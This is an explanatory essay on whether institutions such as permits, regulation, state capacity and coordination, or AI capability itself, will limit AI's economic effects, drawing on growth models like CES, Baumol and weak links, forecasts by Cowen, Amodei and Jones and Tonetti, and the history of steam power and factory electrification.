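# Will institutions or intelligence limit what AI changes?

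## What does it mean to say that institutions, not intelligence, will limit AI?

Many people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) expect the economy to change sharply once models can do most of the thinking that people now do for a living. Many economists doubt this, and Clancy and Besiroglu debate the question at length in *The Great Inflection?*. A common argument for doubt is that institutional constraints, such as permits, regulation, weak government capacity and slow-moving organisations, will determine how fast AI changes ordinary life, and that smarter models will do little to ease these constraints.

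Statistics from late 2026 make this view appealing. AI systems now prove mathematical conjectures that had been open for more than a century, but output per hour in US business grew by only 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That rate is ordinary, since US income per person, a related measure, has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, as the economist Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist (2026). Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annualised 3.6 percent according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but the figure for manufacturing was only 0.3 percent, and growth varies a good deal from quarter to quarter.

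More than half of US businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The Census Bureau, which asks firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks, gets lower but rising figures. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates them at 40.7 percent for firms with 250 or more employees and between 21 and 34 percent for smaller ones. But the use is often shallow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on the same survey, found that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment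 or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

None of this explains why the effect is small. An executive may report no change because the model makes too many mistakes, or because the legal department won't let anyone use it.

### Technical, physical and institutional limits

A technical limit is something AI systems cannot yet do well enough, whatever the rules allow. A physical limit is a delay caused by materials, equipment, energy or the time natural processes take, such as concrete curing or cells dividing. An institutional limit, or institutional bottleneck, is a step that rules, approvals, organisations or politics hold back, and that more intelligence alone does not speed up.

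Most projects face all of these limits at once. Their speed depends on the binding constraint, the limit that sets the pace now, and easing any other limit changes little. Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much. To say that institutions will limit AI is to say that they will soon be the binding constraint, so that adding more intelligence, like hiring more pilots, won't help much.

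"Institutions" is a broad term, and it helps to divide it into four categories. Permits are one-off permissions for a particular project in a particular place. Sector regulation and licensing are standing rules about who may sell a product or practise a profession. State capacity is a government's ability to make decisions, carry them out and enforce them. Coordination is the work of getting people to change what they do together, within one organisation or across several.

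Suppose an AI system designs a promising drug. If the company needs a new factory to make it, it must get building and environmental permits from local authorities. Under sector regulation, the company may not sell the drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted evidence from trials on people, and after that only licensed clinicians may prescribe it. How long the FDA takes depends partly on state capacity, because if applications surged, about the same number of reviewers would have to handle them. Testing the drug and bringing it into use also require coordination. Hospitals have to agree on contracts and recruit patients for the trials, insurers have to decide whether to pay, and doctors have to switch from whatever they prescribed before.

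Some of the delay in this story has nothing to do with institutions. A trial meant to show that patients live longer has to run long enough to see whether they do, which is a physical limit. If the model chose a molecule that doesn't work, the limit is technical, and reforming the FDA won't help.

A smaller case isolates the institutional part better. Jack Clark works at Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei runs. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* that when his baby bumps its head, he asks Claude, the company's model, about it while he dials the advice nurse. However good Claude's assessment is, he can't pass it on to Kaiser Permanente, his health provider, and has to go through a human. Clark added that he didn't think Anthropic's terms of service fully permitted such use, because the company worries about liability, so the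 AI developer is also responsible for part of the restriction.

### The industries that computing passed by

The economist Eli Dourado made this case in *Heretical thoughts on AI* in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release. He started from Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and observed that it still held after the internet and the smartphone. He argued that this was because a few very large industries had bottlenecks that computers did not relieve.

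In housing, the biggest driver of cost in major cities is land-use policy, which locals settle through trust, personal relationships and beating the other side. In energy, the hard part is deployment, because solar farms, pipelines and transmission lines face years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. Obstacles in transport have included the federal government's opposition to cutting cargo train crews by even one person and a fifty-year ban on supersonic flight over land. In health, Dourado cited a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient and attributed most of it to dysfunction in the industry. Better software helped slightly in all four industries, for example in designing turbines and finding oil, but left the main obstacles in place.

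He made an exception for media, which he expected AI to flood with content. Publishing a newsletter doesn't require an environmental impact statement, and the First Amendment keeps the business open to everyone. But media is perhaps 2 percent of world output, so even a complete transformation would barely change the total.

This argument depends on an analogy with earlier computing, which is weak if AI can do some of the institutional work itself. A spreadsheet could not draft a permit application or run a trial, as AI might. Dourado's evidence is also not purely institutional. He dismissed construction robots partly because he doubted such capital-intensive methods, which is a judgement about technology and its cost. A story from the political scientist Yascha Mounk has the same problem. He recounts that in about 2018 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, pointed out of a hotel window and predicted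 that robots would be building homes there within three to five years. Mounk blames zoning, approvals and neighbours for the failed forecast, since builders already know how to build homes. But the robots are also missing in places where builders are free to build.

As a teenager, Dourado tried streaming video over a dial-up modem, got about one frame a second, and decided that online video would never work. He admits he was wrong, but notes that he would have been right to say it would never contribute much to economic growth.

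### Why the slow sectors come to weigh more

Dourado's slow industries hold down the average because they are big, and Cowen argues that success in other industries makes them bigger.

The mechanism is the Baumol effect, also called cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s using the performing arts. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Factories have become far more productive and pay far higher wages, so orchestras have to pay more too if they want to keep their musicians. The price of a concert then rises relative to the price of manufactured goods, because the musicians produce no more than before to cover their higher wages. If people keep buying concerts, concerts take a growing share of spending.

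Growth in the whole economy is roughly the average of growth in its sectors, weighted by their shares of spending:

g = s × g(fast) + (1 − s) × g(slow)

where s is the fast sector's share. Take an economy split evenly between a sector whose productivity grows by 10 percent a year and one that manages 1 percent. Overall growth starts at 5.5 percent. If people insist on buying the two outputs in fixed proportions, the fast sector's falling prices shrink its share to a fifth in about sixteen years, and overall growth drops to 2.8 percent. It goes on falling towards 1 percent, although nothing has slowed in the fast sector. The result depends on people not switching their spending towards whatever has become cheap, an assumption that matters a great deal in models where one slow task caps the whole.

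When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen in January 2025 why AI would not bring growth of 20 percent or more, Cowen first cited cost disease in the parts of the economy that can't use AI well. He set out the rest of his argument a few weeks later in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025). If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the FDA's approval rate would be the constraint, and discovering drugs even faster would gain little. He also expected some sectors to adopt AI slowly, and gave university faculty senates as an example of the resistance to change.

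Cowen argues in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* that the stronger the AI, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you". These factors include energy, data, regulation, institutional sluggishness and human stupidity. His thesis is broader than the institutional one, since an energy shortage can be physical and a data shortage technical, so it misrepresents him to say he blames only regulators.

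Tyler Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, a figure he called "very much a guess" in 2025. He still held that view in May 2026, when he forecast that US growth would rise from 2 to 2.5 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*). He expects the increase to be this small because government, higher education, health care and nonprofits, which make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy, will adjust very slowly.

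Slow sectors alone can't explain Cowen's half-point estimate. If half the economy gained nothing from AI, growth in the other half would have to rise by only one percentage point to add half a point overall. If it rose by ten points, overall growth would rise by five, at least until the Baumol effect set in. So Cowen has to believe that the responsive half will respond slowly too, and he does. In Sana's mid-2026 interview *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, he says that coding has already had its revolution but that few other sectors are so free of bottlenecks. Elsewhere, firms must persuade forty-year-olds to relearn their whole job, or start-ups must displace those firms, which can take a generation. His benchmark is the late 1990s, when better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point. He grants that AI is much better than that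 software was, but says the bottleneck is adoption, not quality. He says he would change his mind if he saw highly inefficient institutions leaping to integrate AI.

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would leave the economy about 16 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. Cowen still expects people looking back then to see two completely different worlds, because growth statistics poorly measure the value of things nobody could buy before, such as a cure for pancreatic cancer.

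### From invention to everyday use

Cowen treats adoption as one large obstacle. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025 and written by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, instead distinguishes four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews recent legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool en masse is diffusion.

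Different things slow each stage. Inventors run short of computing power and herd around fashionable ideas. Innovators have to make a product reliable, which takes real-world practice when errors have serious consequences. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice because thousands of them could not safely learn on the road while they still drove badly, whereas the program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Much of the knowledge a product requires is also unwritten and embedded in the habits of particular organisations. Diffusion then takes time because firms have to reorganise and satisfy regulators; Narayanan and Kapoor cite the FDA's supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act. They expect the economic effects to take decades, and they draw conclusions about safety from that.

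Their most telling evidence concerns software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting, for example, crime or child maltreatment. Most of the roughly 50 uses they had compiled relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety is a major reason newer methods haven't replaced them. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had been flagging cases that doctors already suspected.

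Hospitals that grow cautious after an episode like the sepsis case are responding to a technical failure. Their caution may outlast the failure and then become an institutional limit, but this example doesn't separate the two. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that their conclusion would hold however fast methods improve. The sepsis case can't establish that, because the failure there came from inadequate methods. Their point about reorganising firms supports that claim better.

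### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei accepts much of this but reaches a quite different conclusion. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, and asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence. He names five factors that limit it, only one of which is institutional in the sense used here.

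| What limits intelligence | Amodei's example | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, so experiments take time | Physical |
| Need for data | Particle physicists lack the data to choose between their theories | Mostly physical |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can forecast a chaotic system far ahead | Technical, perhaps for good |
| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits, the behaviour of governments | Institutional |
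| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Physical |

He takes institutional limits seriously, and says regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, though the technologies worked well. He disagrees with Cowen about what happens over time. In the short run, he argues, other factors heavily constrain intelligence, but over the years intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or help to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy.

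In the drug example, Cowen treats the approval rate as fixed, however many ideas AI produces. Amodei thinks the rate depends on the drugs. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to detect a few extra months of survival. Strong effects show up sooner and in fewer patients, and regulators have a faster track for them. The mRNA vaccines for COVID won approval in nine months, though he thinks two would have been enough. He therefore expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He presents these figures as guesses, and he runs a company that sells AI. The vaccines are also a favorable example, because governments were hurrying to respond to a pandemic. But Cowen's version leaves out Amodei's point that a better product can win approval sooner without anyone changing the rules.

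Some critics of this view argue that sufficiently intelligent AI will get around almost any institution by improving the product, moving the work to a place with lighter rules, or speeding up officials' work. Others say economists are blaming institutions for the models' own shortcomings, because the models still make too many mistakes for most firms to give them the work.

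## How much can AI raise output if some steps cannot be sped up?

Suppose AI makes half of an economy's work free and leaves the other half unchanged. Output might not rise at all, might double, or might rise many times over. The result depends on how well the free work can substitute for the rest, and on whether the people and equipment that AI releases can move to the steps that are still slow. Growth economists have a standard model for this, and much of their disagreement with AI optimists is about which numbers to put into it.

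### Why one slow task can cap the whole

The economist Michael Kremer set out the basic idea in 1993. Conversable Economist recounts that his O-ring theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Nearly everything else on the shuttle worked. A weak link is a task that production likewise cannot do without, so its slowness limits total output.

Economists usually write the idea down as a CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution. If production takes n equally important tasks, and firms do an amount x₁ of the first, x₂ of the second and so on, output is

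Y = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + … + xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another.

With two tasks, design and assembly, and one unit of each, output is 1. If AI multiplies the amount of design by 1,000 and σ is 2, output rises 266-fold, because plentiful design largely makes up for scarce assembly. If σ is 0.5, output rises only to 1.998, and no amount of further design can take it past 2. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the design term in the sum shrinks towards zero as design grows, and the assembly term alone determines the total. Every task is essential in this case, and even an infinite amount of one leaves output finite. If σ is 0, the tasks combine in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and the extra design adds nothing.

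The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this function to ask what infinitely productive software would be worth. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US output. If the elasticity σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and unlimited free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Jones uses this figure in talks. With the paper's preferred elasticity of 0.3, the gain is below 1 percent.

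The choice of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, matters more when AI does more of the work. Jones and Tonetti suppose that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, makes up a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive raises output by just under a fifth if σ is 0.3, raises it by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triples it if σ is 0.75.

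They support a low value with the history of computing. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, explains that computers invert matrices at lightning speed but people still decide which matrix to invert. (He adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow the benefits, since breaking one link can be very costly.)

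Direct estimates of the elasticity between tasks are of limited help because most of them measure how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that this overstates the elasticity between tasks, since firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. Others use the estimates without adjustment, which gives elasticities from 0.45 to 0.87 and a much more optimistic forecast.

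### Where the freed resources go

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the same function but gets much larger numbers. It assumes that a fraction f of tasks stays unchanged while AI makes the rest practically free.

Suppose 100 workers are spread over 100 tasks, one on each, and σ is 0.5. AI then takes over 90 of the tasks. Those 90 tasks no longer limit production, which by itself raises output by a factor of f^(1/ρ), or tenfold. If the 90 displaced workers can all move to the ten remaining tasks, each will have ten workers instead of one, and output rises tenfold again. The combined factor is f^((1 − ρ)/ρ), or 100.

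| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if freed workers can move to the remaining tenth of tasks | Gain if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.3 | 27-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 10-fold | None |

Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of every other task constant, so their formula for free software is the one in the right-hand column, with f equal to 1 − s. If the displaced cognitive workers could take up the other two thirds of the economy's tasks, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be about 78 percent, compared with Jones and Tonetti's figure of just under 20 percent. The gap between "2 percent" and "a hundredfold" therefore comes from different assumptions, not different mathematics. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that AI does nine tenths of all tasks, that the released workers are useful elsewhere and that tasks substitute for each other somewhat more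 easily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses Erdil and Besiroglu's expression as a ceiling on how much research an economy could do with unlimited computing power if people still had to do some of it.

Erdil and Besiroglu call this a worst-case argument and trust it less than their other arguments. The calculation assumes infinite input to the tasks that AI makes free. If AI instead added only nine times the existing input to each task, even full automation could raise output no more than tenfold. They also admit that nobody knows what f is. If f is a quarter and σ is a third, output rises eightfold, and they think weak links could then plausibly block explosive growth, which they define as 30 percent or more a year. Even a large increase could also come slowly. Output that grows 30 percent a year rises a hundredfold in less than 18 years, but the same increase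 over fifty years requires growth of less than 10 percent a year.

### When the slow step is an approval

Displaced programmers can retrain as nurses or electricians. If nursing and wiring are the tasks that remain, the middle column of the table is a fair guide once people have had time to change jobs.

It is a poor guide to most institutional bottlenecks. A developer who saves a million dollars on drawings usually can't spend it on more planning officers, because their numbers depend on a public budget. If the law gives neighbours sixty days to comment, an office with ten times the staff still has to wait sixty days. The right-hand column fits these cases better. Its bottom row fits an economy in which every unit of output needs an approval and officials grant only a fixed number each year, so AI that did everything else for free would add no output.

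In a hypothetical example, a power plant takes two years to design, four to permit and three to build, or nine years in all. If AI makes design a hundred times faster, that phase takes about a week and the plant opens after just over seven years, 22 percent sooner. If AI also halves construction time, the total falls to about five and a half years. Faster design and construction cannot bring the total below four years, because the permits still take that long.

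But a long wait for approval delays new plants, while a shortage of reviewers can also limit how many open each year. Suppose AI lets companies start a hundred plants where they used to start one. If officials can review all of them at the same time, a hundred plants open in the eighth year, and the four-year wait doesn't limit how many open each year after that. If officials can approve only one plant a year, the other 99 join a queue, and the main effect of cheap design is to make that queue longer.

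A waiting period slows progress most when each project has to learn from the one before. For example, if each generation of a new reactor takes nine years, four successive generations take 36 years. Making design nearly instant would only reduce the total to 28 years.

### What seventy years of automation suggest

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the task model to AI in a 2019 paper. They treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation and asked why growth had not sped up long ago. They answered that each newly automated task raises the share of income that goes to machines, while the Baumol effect pulls that share back down. These effects can offset each other, so growth can stay steady even if automation continues forever. They also found that growth could explode if AI automated the production of both goods and ideas.

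That paper was theoretical, but Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much past growth came from automation. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later, because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. They estimate that since 1950 machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

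They then ask what would have happened if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, averaged 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Without newly automated tasks, 87 percent of that growth would have been lost, so better machines doing only their 1950 tasks would have raised productivity only slightly.

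This supports the view that institutions will limit what AI changes. If rules or habits keep AI out of new tasks, making it better at the tasks it already does adds little to output.

The estimate relies on figures from ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarises published material, because no statistical agency recorded which tasks American businesses had automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti had the tool list up to 150 essential tasks in a sector, all of which people could in principle perform, and then rate how far businesses had automated each one at different dates. By these ratings, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, which means they took over roughly 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

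Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their own checks show that the result depends heavily on it. If automation went at half the pace ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost no growth would be lost without new automation. The estimate that 87 percent of productivity growth would be lost also depends on the elasticity. It falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen after 1950 without new automation.

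### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to simulate the future, adding a feedback loop. Automation raises output, part of that output funds research, and research improves the machines, which then take over more tasks.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises only to 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13 percent richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the other, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Once machines have taken over the last weak links, growth in the model accelerates without limit and income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in a real economy.

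The strength of the feedback decides between these outcomes. Jones and Tonetti measure it with a number they call Φ, which is approximately

Φ ≈ (growth in workers' own productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth in output

If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes even without population growth. Φ is about 2 for the computer industry. In private business, workers improve by 0.5 percent a year, machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by 3 percent a year, which puts Φ just under 1.

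That is close to the threshold for explosive growth. In an earlier version that Jones and Tonetti presented in January 2026, with σ at 0.5, Φ for the ordinary economy was 1.4 and growth exploded. Even then, they calculated that income would not become infinite for another 178 years. The January version put output in 2060 at 19 percent above trend, not far from the 13 percent in March. The model is therefore a weak guide to whether growth will ever explode, but a better one to how long the acceleration takes if automation keeps its historical pace.

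The fast scenario has since become faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July response to a talk by Jones, describes a version that assumes an even lower elasticity of 0.2. In that version, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 if Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, comes to apply everywhere. The slow scenario hardly changed, according to the slides Jones presented in May.

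Jones and Tonetti compare model economies with and without tasks that people must always do. If 3 percent of tasks are of this kind, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. If machines can take over every task, growth explodes. But when automation follows its historical pattern, the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so growth statistics could fail to show for decades whether there is a permanent barrier.

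### Could AI work on the slow tasks?

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that these simulations contain nothing specific to AI. A growth economist would have recognised all the parts ten years ago. Coey thinks the model is a reasonable account of past automation, but he doubts it will change any optimist's mind and lists several things it leaves out.

Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out inventors' choice of what to work on. It has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks, whereas in practice people have strong reasons to work on the bottleneck. The CES function shows how strong these reasons can be. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move between tasks, automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by 23 percent, but going from 80 to 90 percent automated quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that automation at a constant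 pace would bring slow growth at first and extremely fast growth near the end. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) formally models a related mechanism, in which machines need data to improve. In that model, when tasks are weak links, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps rising.

This reply is strong when the bottleneck is an engineering problem. It is less convincing when the bottleneck is a licence or permit, because the scarcity that lets an inventor profit from removing a bottleneck also lets whoever controls it profit from keeping it in place. For example, a profession that earns high fees because the law requires its members' signatures has good reason to defend that law.

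Coey also suggests counting AI as a kind of worker. Companies can't manufacture more human labour, the slow ingredient in Jones and Tonetti's model, but they can manufacture AI systems. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate what follows if an AI can do an average worker's job on about $15,000 worth of computing hardware and electricity. If society invests a fifth of its income, output in their model grows by 30 percent a year without any new technology, because the workforce expands so fast. The $15,000 comes from a guess at how much computation a human brain performs. If the brain does ten times as much, they say, explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used, although those prices keep falling. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

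Bayesian Investor, whose argument centers on robots, expects them to match people at general physical work around the end of this decade and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The remaining weak links would be things like energy. Bayesian Investor concedes that machines may never take over some work, such as caring for dementia patients, but dismisses such work as unnecessary for growth. That dismissal is too quick, because economic output includes whatever people pay for, and if they insist on human care, the Baumol effect will apply to it.

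Coey's remaining objections concern the numbers that Jones and Tonetti hold constant. Their model assumes that new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate, at a rate economists estimated from earlier decades. AI might change that rate by helping scientists search and combine past work. AI might also make people better at the slow tasks without replacing them, but the model rules this out because it assigns each task to either a person or a machine. Coey admits that the evidence on research is still anecdotal and that it's far easier to suggest extensions to the model than to build them.

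*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and colleagues (2026) that links innovation across sectors in a network. In the model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough. Institutions could still limit growth, because rules and organisations affect how fast automation can advance.

### Tasks are not laws

In these models, some tasks are slow because people do them and people improve slowly. The models don't include institutions such as permit offices or courts. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include helping a dementia patient through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and negotiating a delicate business deal, all of which would be hard for a machine even if no law prevented it. Anyone who uses the model to argue that institutions will limit AI is therefore extending it. The extension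 is natural, and Conversable Economist makes it by saying that organisational and political change can also be an O-ring.

Erdil and Besiroglu, who doubt that regulation will block explosive growth, show how to account for it numerically. If the law requires a person to supervise AI in courtrooms and hospitals, that supervision counts as unautomated work and raises f. With σ at a third and workers free to move, raising f from a tenth to a quarter cuts the gain from 32-fold to eightfold. A rule that covers a modest part of the economy's work can therefore greatly reduce the gain from AI.

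Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the binding constraint on growth is now people's capacity to verify what AI systems have done and to take responsibility for it. Computing power keeps driving down the cost of doing work, while the cost of checking it depends on human time. They think chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can check them in seconds. The need for checking is a technical limit as long as it catches real errors, but it becomes an institutional one if the systems are reliable and the law or an insurer still requires a human signature.

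Their prediction depends on checking staying expensive. AI can check work too, but they warn that a second system may share the first's blind spots and create false confidence. Their argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how quickly the cost of reliable checking will fall.

Laws can also change in ways that tasks in these models cannot. Jones and Tonetti assume that once machines take over a task, they keep it, but a legislature can give the task back to people after a single scandal. It can also remove a weak link at once by repealing a rule, whereas the people in the model improve by half a percent a year. If the last obstacles to AI are mostly legal, growth may be much less smooth than in the simulations.

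## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take, and what held them up?

Economists who expect AI to change the economy slowly often point to earlier general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which people came to use and improve across most of the economy. Crafts (2003) estimates in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that steam gave British productivity its main boost about 80 years after James Watt's engine. Electricity did the same for American growth about 40 years after the first commercial power stations. Institutions had little to do with steam's delay and were only one of several causes of electricity's, so the length of these delays doesn't by itself show that institutions are slow.

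### Steam was a poor bargain for decades

Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used it.

Steam power spread slowly mainly because water power stayed cheaper for most users. Watt's engine needed about 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that had taken 30 pounds in earlier engines, but it still ran at low pressure. High-pressure engines cut the figure to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth, but they needed much better boilers, which took engineers decades to develop. Cornish tin mines, where coal was very expensive, adopted high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century. Textile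 mills couldn't use them profitably until after the Lancashire boiler was invented in the early 1840s.

Crafts finds that steam contributed very little to growth before 1830. His measure adds together the effects of more steam equipment per worker and cheaper steam power. In the published version of the study, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004), he puts the peak contribution about a hundred years after Watt's invention.

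Institutional barriers don't easily explain the pace at which steam power and railways spread in Britain. The most obvious barrier to steam power was Watt's patent, which gave him a legal monopoly until 1800, but steam power in Manchester hardly got cheaper between then and the late 1830s. Each new railway line needed its own Act of Parliament, yet companies had about 7,000 miles of track open by the early 1850s, two decades after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened.

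### How manufacturers learned to use electric motors

In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine or water wheel turned a long metal shaft along the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried power from this line shaft to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to it. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke down, work stopped in a whole room or even the whole factory.

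Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how American manufacturers got rid of this system between the 1880s and the 1920s. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. This approach made sense because owners only had to change the power source of a system that everyone already understood.

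In the 1890s some manufacturers began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for its own group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 of these motors. This arrangement, known as group drive, let managers shut down one department while another worked late. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so this saving made little difference to the total.

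The big gains came from unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. It usually cost more to install than group drive, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. The motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times what group drive would have needed. But once the overhead shafts were gone, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes above them and light the floor properly. They could also extend a department without stopping production in the rest of the plant.

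At an engineers' meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University said that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed it even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

Well-informed engineers understood the advantage of unit drive by 1901, but it did not become the usual system until the 1920s. Electric motors of all kinds provided less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. Homes were also slow to adopt electricity. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, which recounts a 1990 essay by the economic historian Paul David, notes that only 3 percent of residences had electric lighting at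 the turn of the century, two decades after the invention of the light bulb.

The gains appeared in the statistics when unit drive spread. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades and then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

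### Why the gains came only in the 1920s

Part of the delay was technical. Before 1885 most electric motors had less than one horsepower. Alternating-current motors, which were cheaper and simpler than direct-current ones, could not easily change speed. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines they had always built for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their products.

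David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to cost. Factories built around shafts still worked, and scrapping them early rarely paid. Japan's experience supports this. Many small Japanese workshops had never installed steam power, so they had less old equipment to write off, and by 1930 the switch to electricity had gone further in Japan than in the United States. Japan also benefited from copying methods that others had already worked out.

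Public institutions mattered mostly through the supply of electricity. Power got much cheaper for American factories only after about 1914 to 1917. Better generating equipment was one reason, but David and Wright also credit political changes that let utilities largely escape regulation by town governments, raise capital and build regional networks. Britain kept many small local suppliers for longer. Parliament created a Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid went up between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. The fragmented supply system had probably delayed Britain by years, but the government removed that obstacle quickly once it decided to.

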